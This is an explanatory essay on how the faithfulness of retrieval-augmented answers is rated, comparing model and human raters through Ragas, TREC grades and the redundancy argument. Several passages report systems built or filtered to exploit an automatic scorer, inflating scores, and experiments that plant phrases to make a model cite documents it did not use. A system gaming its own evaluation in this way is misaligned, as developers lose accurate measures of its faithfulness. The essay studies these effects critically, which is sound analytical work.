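# Should Language Models Rate the Faithfulness of Their Own Retrieval-Augmented Answers, or Should Humans?

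## How retrieval-augmented answers are produced and rated

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. A search component first picks a few passages that seem relevant to the question from a collection of documents. The model then writes its answer with those passages in its input. Companies use RAG to answer questions from their own files, and search engines use it to place a written answer above the list of links. Google's AI Overviews is probably the most widely seen example. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites Google's own figure of more than 2 billion users.

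The answer should be based on the retrieved passages, but sometimes it isn't. Developers therefore want to know how faithful an answer is, meaning how far the passages support its claims, whether or not the passages are true. People are slow at comparing answers with their sources, so developers often give the job to a language model, sometimes the same one that wrote the answer, though there is disagreement about whether they should.

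### From question to cited answer

Ros, Pov and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering*, built a fairly typical system that answers questions in Khmer from official documents. They first cut the documents into more than 7,000 short chunks. An embedding model, a small network that turns a text into a long list of numbers, then converted each chunk, giving texts with similar meanings similar numbers. When a question arrives, the same model converts it too, and the system selects the three chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's. The system adds these chunks to the language model's input with the question and an instruction to use only the material provided. The language model then generates the answer.

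Many systems also attach citations. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires them in its track for RAG systems. In the 2024 track, participants split each answer into sentences and linked each sentence to as many as 20 passages from a collection of about 113 million (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*).

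Some newer systems search more than once. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the retrieve-once pipeline with "agentic" RAG, in which the language model searches, reads the results, and may search again with a better query before it answers. Repeated searching can make up for a bad first search, but it can also carry an early mistake into every later step. In both designs a model writes the answer from retrieved passages, so neither guarantees that the answer is faithful to them.

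### Why answers still depart from their passages

The model can answer without using the retrieved passages, even when it is instructed to stay within them. That instruction is only part of the input, and the model's output also depends on what it learned in training.

Sometimes the search fails to find the right passage. In the Khmer system, the best of three embedding models placed the right chunk among the top three for only 28.5% of questions, although it found some chunk from the right document for 70%. A model with the wrong passages should decline to answer. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested whether three commercial products do so, using 18 questions whose answers were missing from the document collection. Over three rounds, the products answered these questions 16.7%, 22.2% and 98.1% of the time. The researchers work for the vendor of the product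 with the lowest rate, and they disclose that the three products did not all receive the same instructions. Of the 53 answers from the product with the highest rate, 33 were factually correct but unfaithful, because the model had supplied them from its training.

Even with the right passage in its input, a model can answer incorrectly. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the company Seekr tested two open models from 2024 on 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. With only the correct statement in the input, the models answered 95.0% and 92.5% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell when the input also included similar statements from other years. Mishra and colleagues also note that models often overlook relevant material in the middle of a long input.

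A model may also answer from what it learned in training instead of from the retrieved text. Earlier experiments summarised in *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) found that even very capable models frequently ignored retrieved text that contradicted their training. *MemoReason* (2026) compares questions about real things with matched questions about fictitious ones. Models appeared more likely to answer without sufficient evidence when the subject was real, but the difference was not statistically significant.

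An answer can also follow its source closely and still add an unsupported detail. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) gives the example of a news text about a woman who could face 15 years in prison. The model's summary kept the 15 years but added an arrest date that the text did not support. Errors like this are hard to spot because the invented detail reads like the rest of the answer.

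A citation doesn't prove that the cited document influenced the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model may answer from memory and attach a citation that looks plausible, or even one that happens to support the statement.

Xu and colleagues sent 55,393 trending queries to Google over 40 days in March and April 2026 and broke the resulting AI Overviews into 98,020 claims. They classed 11.0% of the claims as unsupported by the cited pages. Of all the claims, 4.1% contradicted or conflicted with the pages, and 7.0% had no match in the page text that the researchers' software could retrieve. Some of that 7.0% may be supported by text the software missed.

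### Rating an answer claim by claim

The best-known automatic method comes from Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*. Its attraction is that it needs no correct answer written by a person, which developers seldom have. It works in two steps, each of them a written instruction to a language model. The model first receives the question and the answer and breaks every sentence of the answer into one or more short statements. It then receives the passages and the list of statements, and for each statement it writes a brief explanation followed by a verdict, yes or no, on whether the passages support it. If S is the set of statements and V the subset with a yes, the faithfulness score is

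F = |V| / |S|

so a score of 1 means that the passages support everything in the answer, and 0 that they support nothing. The formula has since spread well beyond the original software. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, includes it in OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

Suppose someone asks about Saturday hours and printing at a local library. The system retrieves a passage stating that the library is open from 10 to 4 on Saturdays and has two printers for visitors on the ground floor. The model answers, "On Saturdays the library opens at 10 and closes at 4. Visitors can print on the ground floor, and a page costs ten cents."

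| Claim | Do the passages support it? |
|---|---|
| The library opens at 10 on Saturdays. | Yes |
| The library closes at 4 on Saturdays. | Yes |
| Visitors can print on the ground floor. | Yes |
| A printed page costs ten cents. | No |

Three of the four claims have support, so F = 3/4 = 0.75. The price may well be right, but the score measures only whether the passages support the claims.

The score depends a good deal on how the model splits the answer into statements. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ispas, Simon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that Albert Einstein was born in Barcelona, Spain, in 1879, which it splits into statements about the country, the city and the year. If the passages support only the year, the score is 1/3. If the same sentence were split into just place and year, the score would be 1/2. The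 formula also gives every statement equal weight, so a wrong drug dose would lower the score no more than a wrong page number.

### Rating an answer sentence by sentence

The TREC evaluations avoid the splitting step. Their unit is a whole sentence paired with a passage it cites, and the rater, human or model, chooses one of three grades:

- **Full support:** the passage supports all of the information in the sentence.
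- **Partial support:** the passage supports some of the information and leaves other parts without support.
- **No support:** the passage supports no part of the sentence.

A sentence without any citation automatically gets "no support". For sentences with citations, the raters judged only the first passage cited, to save effort. Thakur and colleagues count full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. Weighted precision is the sum of these values divided by the number of citations judged, and weighted recall is the same sum divided by the number of sentences. For example, if an answer has one sentence with full support, one with partial support and one without a citation, its weighted precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and its weighted recall is 1.5/3 = 0.5. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that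 the organisers kept the same grades and weights the following year.

If both sentences of the library answer cite the passage, the sentence about opening hours gets full support and the one about printing gets partial support. The weighted score happens to be 0.75 again. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) explains that this related track uses the same three grades but gives credit only for full support. Under that rule, the library answer would score 0.5.

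Ragas compares a claim with everything the system retrieved, while the TREC raters compare a sentence with the passage it cites. An answer that draws on one passage and cites another can therefore score well on Ragas and badly at TREC. Neither method grades claims that the source contradicts separately from claims it never mentions, although a reader would probably care about the difference.

The rater need not be a large general-purpose model. According to Ragas' current documentation, *Faithfulness*, the yes-or-no step can instead use HHEM-2.1-Open, a small free classifier that Vectara trained to detect unsupported text. *HalluGuard* (2025) describes several similar detectors, including MiniCheck, IBM's Granite Guardian and Lynx. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) look for signs of unfaithfulness in a language model's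 internal activity, without asking any model for a verdict. Some detectors return a single number for the whole answer and others mark the suspect words, but *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) objects that neither kind shows the user which part of the source bears on the claim.

### Measuring a system and acting on a verdict

People use these ratings to measure how faithful a system is and to control which answers users see. To measure faithfulness, a developer rates a few hundred answers and averages the scores to learn whether a new version of the system is more faithful than the old one. Errors on single answers matter less here, because some cancel out in the average. When ratings are used to withhold or change answers before users see them, every error affects a user.

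Mulakkayala and colleagues studied how to correct faulty answers after they are flagged, noting that a flag alone does not help the reader. They took 916 answers that a trained detector had flagged, split them into claims, and had a language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, check each claim against the source. They then compared three ways of handling a claim that failed the check: deleting it, replacing it with a sentence from the source, and rewriting it. Deletion removed the most unsupported content, according to three language models that judged the results (including Qwen-2.5-32B), and left 64.3% of the original text. Rewriting left 80.1% of the text but also more of the unsupported content.

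Two measures of such a check are its detection rate, the share of unfaithful claims it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of faithful claims it flags. The researchers compared the Qwen check with human annotations, which they could match to the claims only approximately. It flagged 1,035 of 1,206 unsupported claims, a detection rate of 86%, and 1,549 of 5,715 supported claims, a false alarm rate of 27%. Because there were far more supported claims, about 60% of its flags were false alarms.

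Using the same automatic check to filter a system's citations and to score them can inflate the scores. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) describes systems that filtered their own citations with an automatic support check before submission to TREC. Citation support rose from 0.83 to 0.99 in a track scored by a similar automatic check, while the methods ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 in a different track scored by human annotators. The tracks differ in other ways, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a near-perfect score is weak evidence of faithfulness when the system has already used the scoring check as a filter. This problem is an example of circularity, in which scores are inflated because the system and its rater share a model or a method.

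### Who does the rating

In self-rating, the model that wrote the answer also judges it. The original Ragas experiment came close to this. ChatGPT wrote the test answers, and a version of GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT at the time, rated them. In second-model rating, a different model judges the answer. For example, Ros and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rate the answers of five smaller models. The distinction is less clear when the writer and rater are different models from the same family, because they share much of their training. Mulakkayala and colleagues worried about this because their judge of the repaired answers belonged to the same family as the checker, so they added judges from two other families.

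Human raters can grade from scratch or review a model's label. In 2024, NIST's trained assessors graded 6,742 sentence-passage pairs from scratch and another 4,165 with GPT-4o's label shown, which they could keep or correct. Only the first set is human-only judgement, because people who see a label first may be more likely to agree with it.

Two more statistics compare raters with each other. Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. Two raters who each approve 80% of claims at random will agree on 68% of them, so if two raters with those approval rates agree on 84%, kappa is only 0.5. Kendall's tau measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same systems. With no ties, it is the number of pairs of systems that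 both raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A rater who is too generous to every system by the same amount can still reach a tau of 1, so tau can show that a rater is good enough for choosing between systems, but it doesn't help in deciding whether to block a particular answer.

### The case against model raters

The case against giving this job to a language model has three parts.

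According to the redundancy argument, which applies most strongly to self-rating, rating an answer repeats work already done. The system has searched for relevant passages, and the model has written its answer from them under an instruction to use nothing else. To rate the answer, a model must reread the passages and judge again whether they support the text. If the model read them correctly the first time, the rating adds nothing, and if it misread them, it will probably do so again.

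The objection to using a different model to solve that problem is that it can make results worse, because it makes errors of its own. It may flag a sound claim, which a system that acts on the flag will then delete or rewrite. It may also approve a bad claim and give the developer unwarranted confidence.

The remaining argument is that people should judge faithfulness because they are more competent to do so. Whether an answer is true to its sources depends on what the sources meant in context and on how a reader will understand the answer. A list of yes-or-no verdicts on separate claims can miss both.

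## Faithfulness, correctness and contextual truth

The argument for human raters depends on what it means for an answer to be true to its sources. Faithfulness scores measure whether the retrieved passages support the answer's claims. Supported claims may still be false, and even a fully supported answer can mislead readers about the sources.

### Faithful answers and true answers

A claim is correct if it is true of the world, whatever the passages contain. In *RAGVUE*, Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald (2026) point out that an answer can be true without support, or fully supported by outdated evidence. Suppose the library's passage is a year old. The printers are still on the ground floor, but the library now closes at 2 on Saturdays instead of 4. Printing costs ten cents a page, which the passage doesn't mention.

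| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "Visitors can print on the ground floor." | "The library closes at 4 on Saturdays." |
| **Unfaithful** | "A printed page costs ten cents." | "Printing is free." |

Misleading passages can produce many answers that are faithful but false. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), the open model Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of the questions in one test set correctly from memory, but only 42.0% when it received misleading passages. On another set, its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 36.0%. A faithfulness score would not detect this problem, because an answer copied from a misleading passage is fully supported by it.

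Someone who only wants a fact may not mind a true but unfaithful answer, like those one commercial product gave do Rosario and colleagues. A company that uses a model to answer employees' questions from its own handbook probably would mind, since what the model learned about companies in general may not be true of that company.

Some software uses a weaker definition, under which a claim is faithful unless it contradicts the passages. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), systems that received passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while a model that received none scored 0.978 because its answers had nothing to contradict. Under the Ragas formula, which requires support, that model's answers would score 0.

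### Citations the model did not use

A model that cites a document naming Berlin as the capital of Germany may still have taken the answer from memory. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) calls a citation "correct" if the document supports the claim, and "faithful" only if the document also had a causal effect on the claim. Since "faithful" already has another meaning here, the terms "supporting citation" and "used citation" are clearer.

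The researchers looked for citations to documents that the model had not really used. They tested Command-R+, a large model that Cohere trained for RAG, on questions with answers in Wikipedia. The model first answered each question with citations. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from the answer, added it to the end of a document that the model had not cited for that phrase, and had the model answer again. In one case they added "Carl Weathers" to a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model then cited this text, along with two of its original sources, for the claim that Weathers played Apollo Creed in the Rocky films.

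The phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers, and the researchers discarded the rest. How often the model cited the altered document in the remaining answers depended on the kind of document:

| Document that received the phrase | Answers | Cited the altered document |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Already cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

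In their abstract, the researchers write that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. This overstates their result, because the 57% is a share of trials with planted text, not of ordinary citations. The experiment shows that matching words can easily lead a model to cite a document, but it doesn't show how often models cite documents they haven't used.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they planted four words in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, the citation moved to that passage for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on web text. They also added a control run without the planted words, where the rate was zero by design. They allowed only one citation per sentence, whereas Command-R+ cited about three documents per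 statement, which may partly explain why their rates were lower. They also mention a more benign explanation, that a model citing the passage once it contains the words may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They have not checked by hand how often this happens.

This problem affects human and model raters alike, because the answer and its passages look the same whether or not the answering model used the citation. *How Do LLMs Cite?* argues that finding out requires examining the model's internal computation. A reader who only wants to check a claim can use any citation that supports it. Whether the model used the source matters more when the source changes. If the library posts new hours, a system that relies on the page will give them, while one that answers from memory may keep giving the old ones.

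### Hedges and small inferences

Some answers are hard to rate even against a single short text. Tamber, Bao and colleagues give an example in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, using a news report about an explosion at a chemical plant in China. In the report, the plant makes "a reportedly carcinogenic chemical", and there were "no reports of casualties or toxic leaks" after an earlier explosion. A summary by the model Grok-3 changed these to "a carcinogenic chemical" and "no casualties or leaks". A model rater flagged both changes.

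The summary may be right that nobody was hurt in the earlier explosion, but it is more certain than the report. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a workable rule for this. A summary may repeat a statement with confidence if the source attributes it to someone identifiable, but must keep the uncertainty if the attribution is anonymous. "Reportedly" identifies nobody, so the summary must keep the hedge. Raters checking claim by claim can apply this rule if their instructions tell them to compare how certain the two texts are.

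The same news report also shows how much a rating depends on the rater's standard. The local government had planned the plant for Xiamen, then moved it elsewhere after protests. The model rater flagged the phrase "was relocated from Xiamen" because the report described the plant only as "slated for" the city. When Ding and colleagues labelled another summary of the report, they accepted that phrase and objected only to an ambiguous date.

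Small inferences are also hard to rate. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, discuss a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth, February 25, 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. If a model writes that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, his age follows from the dates but isn't stated in the passage. Other inferences require knowledge from outside the source. In an example from Ding and colleagues, the source mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. Readers who don't know that the tournament's winner gets a green jacket can't confirm the claim from the source alone.

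Ding and colleagues put sentences that need outside knowledge in a separate category. Their annotators labelled 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries and judged 61% explicitly supported, 13% implicitly supported, 9% dependent on outside knowledge, and about 15% unfaithful. A system's score could therefore change considerably depending on whether raters count the 9% as faithful.

Recent instructions for model raters differ on this point. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) requires the rater to treat a claim without explicit support as unsupported, which might exclude even Harrison's age. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) accepts what follows directly from the document but no added detail, "even a plausible one", so Harrison's age would pass and the Masters wins probably wouldn't. *WinSyn* (2026) counts common knowledge as supported, so a rater who considers the green jacket common knowledge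 would accept both. Each rule is defensible, but two faithfulness scores are hard to compare if the raters followed different ones, so human raters need a rule as much as models do.

### Passages that qualify or contradict each other

Suppose the library system also retrieves a notice that the library is closed on Saturdays in July and August. Someone asks in July about Saturday hours, and the model answers that the library opens at 10, citing the original passage. The answer is wrong, but it would get full support under the TREC method because the cited passage backs all of it. A rater following the Ragas method would have both passages but might still approve the claim because one of them supports it.

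Rashkin and colleagues anticipated such cases. They told human annotators to count an answer as not fully attributable if its wording is misleading or it leaves out important context. Annotators can apply that rule only if they see the notice.

A text can also mislead through the order in which it presents events. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, split summaries of television episodes and books into events and had a model rewrite the summaries with the same events in a different order. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. In the altered version, each event is still accurate by itself, but Amy goes out with John first, which seems to provoke the violence.

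The researchers then measured how well various raters separated the accurate summaries from the altered ones. Their measure is roughly the share of comparisons in which the accurate text scores higher, so 50% is chance. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, reached 50.5% when it checked one fact at a time and 64.2% when it read the whole text at once. The higher score is still poor, and current models may well do better, but the comparison shows that splitting the text removed information the model could have used. The researchers also built a claim-by-claim method that checks the order of events, and it outperformed the existing ones by over 8%.

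When passages contradict each other, two incompatible answers can each have full support. If one passage gives the library's closing time as 4 and another as 2, either answer passes a check against the passage it cites. An answer faithful to the sources as a whole would mention both times or explain why one is more reliable.

Models don't always handle such conflicts well. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six fairly small open models multiple-choice questions, each with one correct and one false passage. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly both from memory and with the correct passage alone. The models chose the false passage's answer 38.1% of the time when that passage came first, and 3.9% when it came second. The study didn't test models as raters, but a model rater could plausibly be sensitive to order too.

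### The wrong passage, or too little of the right one

An answer can also be faithful to a passage that doesn't apply to the question, as when the models in Seekr's test used a financial statement from the wrong year. Wang and colleagues studied this with questions such as what a state's minimum wage was on a certain date, paired with a passage that gave the true figure for another date. On questions the models could answer from memory, such a passage led them to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time. A false passage about the right date did so 75.4% of the time. Adding the correct passage reduced errors from the misapplied passage to 0.9%.

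A claim-by-claim check can miss this kind of error if the rater reads the claim without considering the question. If a user asks for the wage in 2015 and the model gives the 2016 figure without naming the year, a rater who finds that figure in the passage may approve it. Rashkin and colleagues avoid this by rating what a sentence means in its context. In this context, the answer means that the figure was the wage in 2015, which the passage does not support.

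The rater therefore needs to see the question, although that may not be enough. In a separate task, Wang and colleagues asked their models whether a misapplied passage fitted the question. The models recognised only 62.4% of the mismatches, even though every passage stated its date, place or subject.

Sometimes the retrieved passages are on the right subject but don't contain enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if and only if there is an answer to the question that is plausible given the information in the context. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory passages are insufficient. The definition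 doesn't require the answer to be right, so a sufficient context can still lead to a false answer.

Insufficient passages can be worse than none. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, report that Google's open model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly without any passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones. Larger models did better, but their correct answers didn't always come from the passages. Joren and colleagues report that leading models answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases with insufficient context, sometimes because they knew the answer from training and sometimes probably because they guessed right on a yes-or-no question.

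A sufficiency check can also show whether a refusal was justified. A model that says it doesn't know makes no unsupported claim about the subject, even if the answer was in its passages. *Orbit AI* (2026) notes that a response can therefore be faithful but incorrect if it says evidence is missing when the question is answerable. Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched human labels of sufficiency in 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. The set is small, but the result suggests that models can make this judgement well.

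### Contextual truth

All of these cases concern whether an answer is true to its sources, but simply comparing claims with passages misses several of them. We can use "contextual truth" as a working term for the broader standard, though it is not an established one. An answer has contextual truth if its reader will understand from it what the sources mean in their own context.

Contextual truth builds on a test by Rashkin and colleagues. They interpret a sentence s in its context, then ask whether a "generic hearer" would agree with "According to P, s", where P is the source. Contextual truth applies to the whole answer, including what it leaves out and the order in which it presents events. It also replaces the generic hearer with the person who will read the answer. It does not require the sources to be right, so an answer that accurately conveys an outdated page can be contextually true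 but incorrect.

| Case | What a rater needs besides the claim and its passage |
|---|---|
| Dropped hedge | A rule about certainty |
| Small inference | A rule about inferences, and sometimes outside knowledge |
| Conflicting passages | All the retrieved passages |
| Sentence that another passage qualifies | All the retrieved passages, and sometimes the full documents |
| Events in a misleading order | The whole answer and the whole source |
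| Passage about the wrong year, place or subject | The question, and sometimes the reader's situation |
| Passages too thin to answer from | The question and all the retrieved passages |

A claim-by-claim check with clear rules can settle the dropped hedge and most small inferences. The other cases require looking beyond individual claims, and a few depend on the reader's purpose. Someone who asks in July whether the library opens on Saturdays probably wants to visit soon and needs to know about the summer closure, but someone comparing the usual hours of several libraries may not.

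### Does context require a human rater?

A developer can give most of the information in the table to a model as well as to a person. A person who sees only one sentence and one passage will also miss the summer closure. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) measured the effect of missing text by accident. A model rater checked whether citations supported claims in answers about research papers, and it agreed with two human annotators on only 50 to 54 of 100 claims. The software had cut off some of the evidence after 1,500 characters. With the full passages, agreement rose to between 65 and 69. The two annotators agreed with each other on 94, so the missing text explained only part of the gap.

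Ding and colleagues also gave GPT-5 web pages that their annotators had collected. With these pages, its labels for sentences that need outside knowledge became more precise, but it still missed many of those sentences, mostly because it labeled them as faithful.

In *RCMN* (2026), which examines misleading public messages, models could often infer how readers would likely interpret a claim when given a little context, although this may seem the most human part of the task. They were much less reliable at identifying how a message misled, particularly when it left something out. This difficulty again comes partly from missing information.

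People have an advantage if they know the reader or will use the answer themselves. A nurse, for example, may know how a colleague is likely to use an answer about a dose. Hired annotators usually don't know this, and Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that annotators' judgements vary with cultural background and expertise. The need for context is therefore mainly a reason to give raters more information. The gap that remained in Cochran's test after the model had the full passages is better evidence for using people, though it comes from one model rater and 100 claims.

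## Whether checking an answer repeats the work of producing it

The redundancy argument has three premises:

1. The model had the passages when it wrote the answer, with instructions to use nothing else.
2. Rating the answer puts the same question to the same material.
3. Asking the same question again yields no new information.

If all three are true, the rating adds nothing. The closest published argument is in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024). Soboroff works at NIST, which runs TREC. His article is about relevance judgments, the labels that record which documents a search system should have found, rather than written answers.

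### Retrieval and evaluation as the same problem

To compare search systems, TREC's organisers collect the documents that each system ranks highest for a set of search needs. Assessors read these documents and label each one relevant or not, which usually takes a team of six people two to four weeks per track. The organisers then score the systems against these labels. A language model could produce the labels much faster.

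Soboroff objects that retrieval and evaluation are the same problem. A search system predicts which documents are relevant, and so does an assessor, so anyone could treat the system's output as the truth and score the assessor against it. If developers believed that a model was a good judge of relevance, they would use it as the search system. The only reason they don't use human assessors that way is that people can't read a whole collection for every query.

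He adds that an answer key limits the performance anyone can measure. A test collection consists of documents D, search needs S and an answer key R, which lists the relevant documents for each need. A system ranks the documents, and a metric E scores the ranking by comparing it with R. An ideal ranking puts every document that R lists as relevant ahead of all the others. The theorem states that no other ranking can score higher. To do so, a ranking would need relevant documents at the top that the ideal ranking lacks there. But the ideal ranking already has every document listed in R at the top, and E counts any others as irrelevant, so they can't raise the score.

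This is almost true by definition, but it can cause a better system to score lower. Suppose that documents 1, 2, 3 and 4 are all relevant, but the assessor overlooked document 4. One system returns 1, 2, 3 and an irrelevant document, in that order. A better system returns 4, 1, 2 and 3. A metric that rewards relevant documents near the top will give the better system the lower score, because its first result counts as irrelevant under the assessor's answer key.

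If a language model writes the answer key, the same model used as a search system gets a perfect score. A later model that corrects some of the first model's mistakes will score lower. The scores then mainly measure how closely each system resembles the model that wrote the key.

Soboroff acknowledges that the theorem applies equally to human labels. A second assessor scored against the first one's labels would get a less than perfect score by disagreeing with them. He considers reports of "super-human" results on such benchmarks to be measurement error. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer people as assessors. Soboroff prefers them on a separate premise, that search systems exist to extend people's ability to understand information, so human performance is the right ideal.

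He also exempts models that have information the systems they evaluate lack. In one earlier study, researchers trained a classifier on human labels for some documents and used it to label other documents for the same search needs. The search systems lacked the classifier's relevance information, so its labels could still be used to evaluate them.

### What carries over to faithfulness

The same ceiling applies under the Ragas formula, where no answer can score higher than 1. If the rater wrongly rejects small inferences, such as George Harrison's age when his first solo album came out, a system that makes them correctly will score lower than one that only copies sentences. The scores therefore can't show that a system reads its sources better than the rater does.

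The penalty for unlabelled documents doesn't apply to faithfulness ratings. Organisers fix the relevance labels before later systems are tested, and the metric treats any document without a label as irrelevant. A faithfulness rater reads each new answer, so a claim never loses points just for being new.

The suggestion that developers should use a good rater as the system also needs some adjustment. A model that grades documents can rank them by sorting on its grades, but grading claims does not produce an answer. Developers can use a claim rater to remove claims or to choose among several answers. This may well improve the system, but the rater can then no longer measure the system independently.

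The bigger difference is in the conclusions, because a limit on what a model can measure doesn't make its ratings redundant. A proofreader who writes worse than the author can still find typing errors, and a model that reads no better than the system that wrote the answer can still flag some of its mistakes. Soboroff's argument is a good reason to distrust a model's ratings of systems that may be better than it is, but it doesn't show that those ratings contain no information.

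### When the rater becomes part of the system

Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) warned about circularity in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*. If the same model both retrieves documents and judges their relevance, its scores will be too high and possibly perfect. Systems that work differently, for example by matching keywords, may get unfairly low scores.

They consider two replies. The first is that the model used for judging may be too expensive to use for searching. They answer that a system could still use it to re-rank a few documents at the end. The second is that the judge may have more information than the search system. They answer that if people supply the extra information, people remain essential, and if software collects it, the search system could probably collect it too.

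*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) tested this worry in the 2024 TREC track for RAG systems by comparing four ways of labelling documents, from fully manual to fully automatic. The automatic labels came from UMBRELA, a tool that has a language model grade each passage. Fully manual and fully automatic labelling produced similar rankings of the participating systems, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89, and the researchers concluded that automatic labels could replace manual ones.

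Clarke and Dietz (2024) disagreed in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. Automatic and manual rankings agreed much less on the best systems, with a tau of 0.51 for the top 20. Clarke's team also entered a system designed to exploit automatic scoring. It collected the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had a model compare the highest-graded ones in pairs. The system came fifth under automatic assessment and 28th under manual assessment. Assessors manually judged only 27 queries, so some of the gap may be noise, but it was in the direction the team intended.

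Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA. They re-ranked each system's results with UMBRELA's labels and scored the new rankings with both those labels and human labels. Among the top 60 systems, tau fell from 0.84 to 0.63 after re-ranking. Among the top five it was −0.40, so the two methods put more pairs of systems in opposite orders than in the same order. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels.

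The simulation also produced a result that counts against the redundancy argument. According to the human labels, re-ranking with UMBRELA consistently improved the systems. The extra pass by a language model added something the original searches had missed, even though using UMBRELA for both re-ranking and evaluation ruined the measurement. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends avoiding an automatic evaluation procedure if the system may contain the same procedure or a closely related one.

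Citation checks seem to follow this pattern, though there is less evidence. In *Insider Knowledge*, filtering raised the automatic citation scores. The researchers also read two reports on one topic, one of them from a version that used the evaluator's prompts and list of key facts. They could not agree on which report contained more relevant facts, but one researcher found the citations in the filtered report more faithful.

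Checking can be circular even when the judge and the producer are different models. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) used versions of Google's Gemini to judge search rankings produced by other language models and rankings built from human relevance labels. On one test set, the best ranking built from human labels scored 0.892 with human judges, and a Gemini model's ranking scored 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the ranking built from human labels fell to 0.864 and the Gemini model's ranking rose to 0.947. Rankings by older models from another family, T5, also overtook the one built from human labels.

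The researchers treat this as a clear bias towards model-based rankings, and it may be, but the comparison was not neutral. Human labels determined the order of the first ranking, so it was bound to do best when scored with the same labels, as Soboroff's theorem predicts. The experiment shows convincingly that models agree with each other more than with the assessors, but it can't show who was right about a disputed document.

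### Judging one claim and writing a whole answer

The first premise is only partly true, because a model given the passages and told to keep to them may still depart from them.

Checking an answer differs from writing it in ways the second premise leaves out. To write the library answer, the model had to choose which passages and details to use and put them into sentences. It had many chances to add something, and it added the price. The rater receives the finished claim that a printed page costs ten cents and only has to look for a price in the passage. How much the tasks differ depends on the rating method. A TREC rater sees one sentence and one passage, while a model asked to give the whole answer a single score based on all the passages comes closer to repeating the writer's work.

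*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to measure what a check adds. In its experiments, one model solves problems and another accepts or rejects the solutions. "Verifier gain" is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, minus the share of all solutions that are correct. It estimates how much accuracy would improve if the first model kept trying until the second accepted a solution.

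The same measure works for claims. Let a be the share of claims that are faithful, t the share of faithful claims the rater approves, and f the share of unfaithful claims it approves. Then

gain = at / (at + (1 − a)f) − a

If some claims are faithful and others aren't, the gain is zero only when t equals f, meaning that the rater approves unfaithful claims exactly as often as faithful ones. The redundancy argument is strictly true only in that case.

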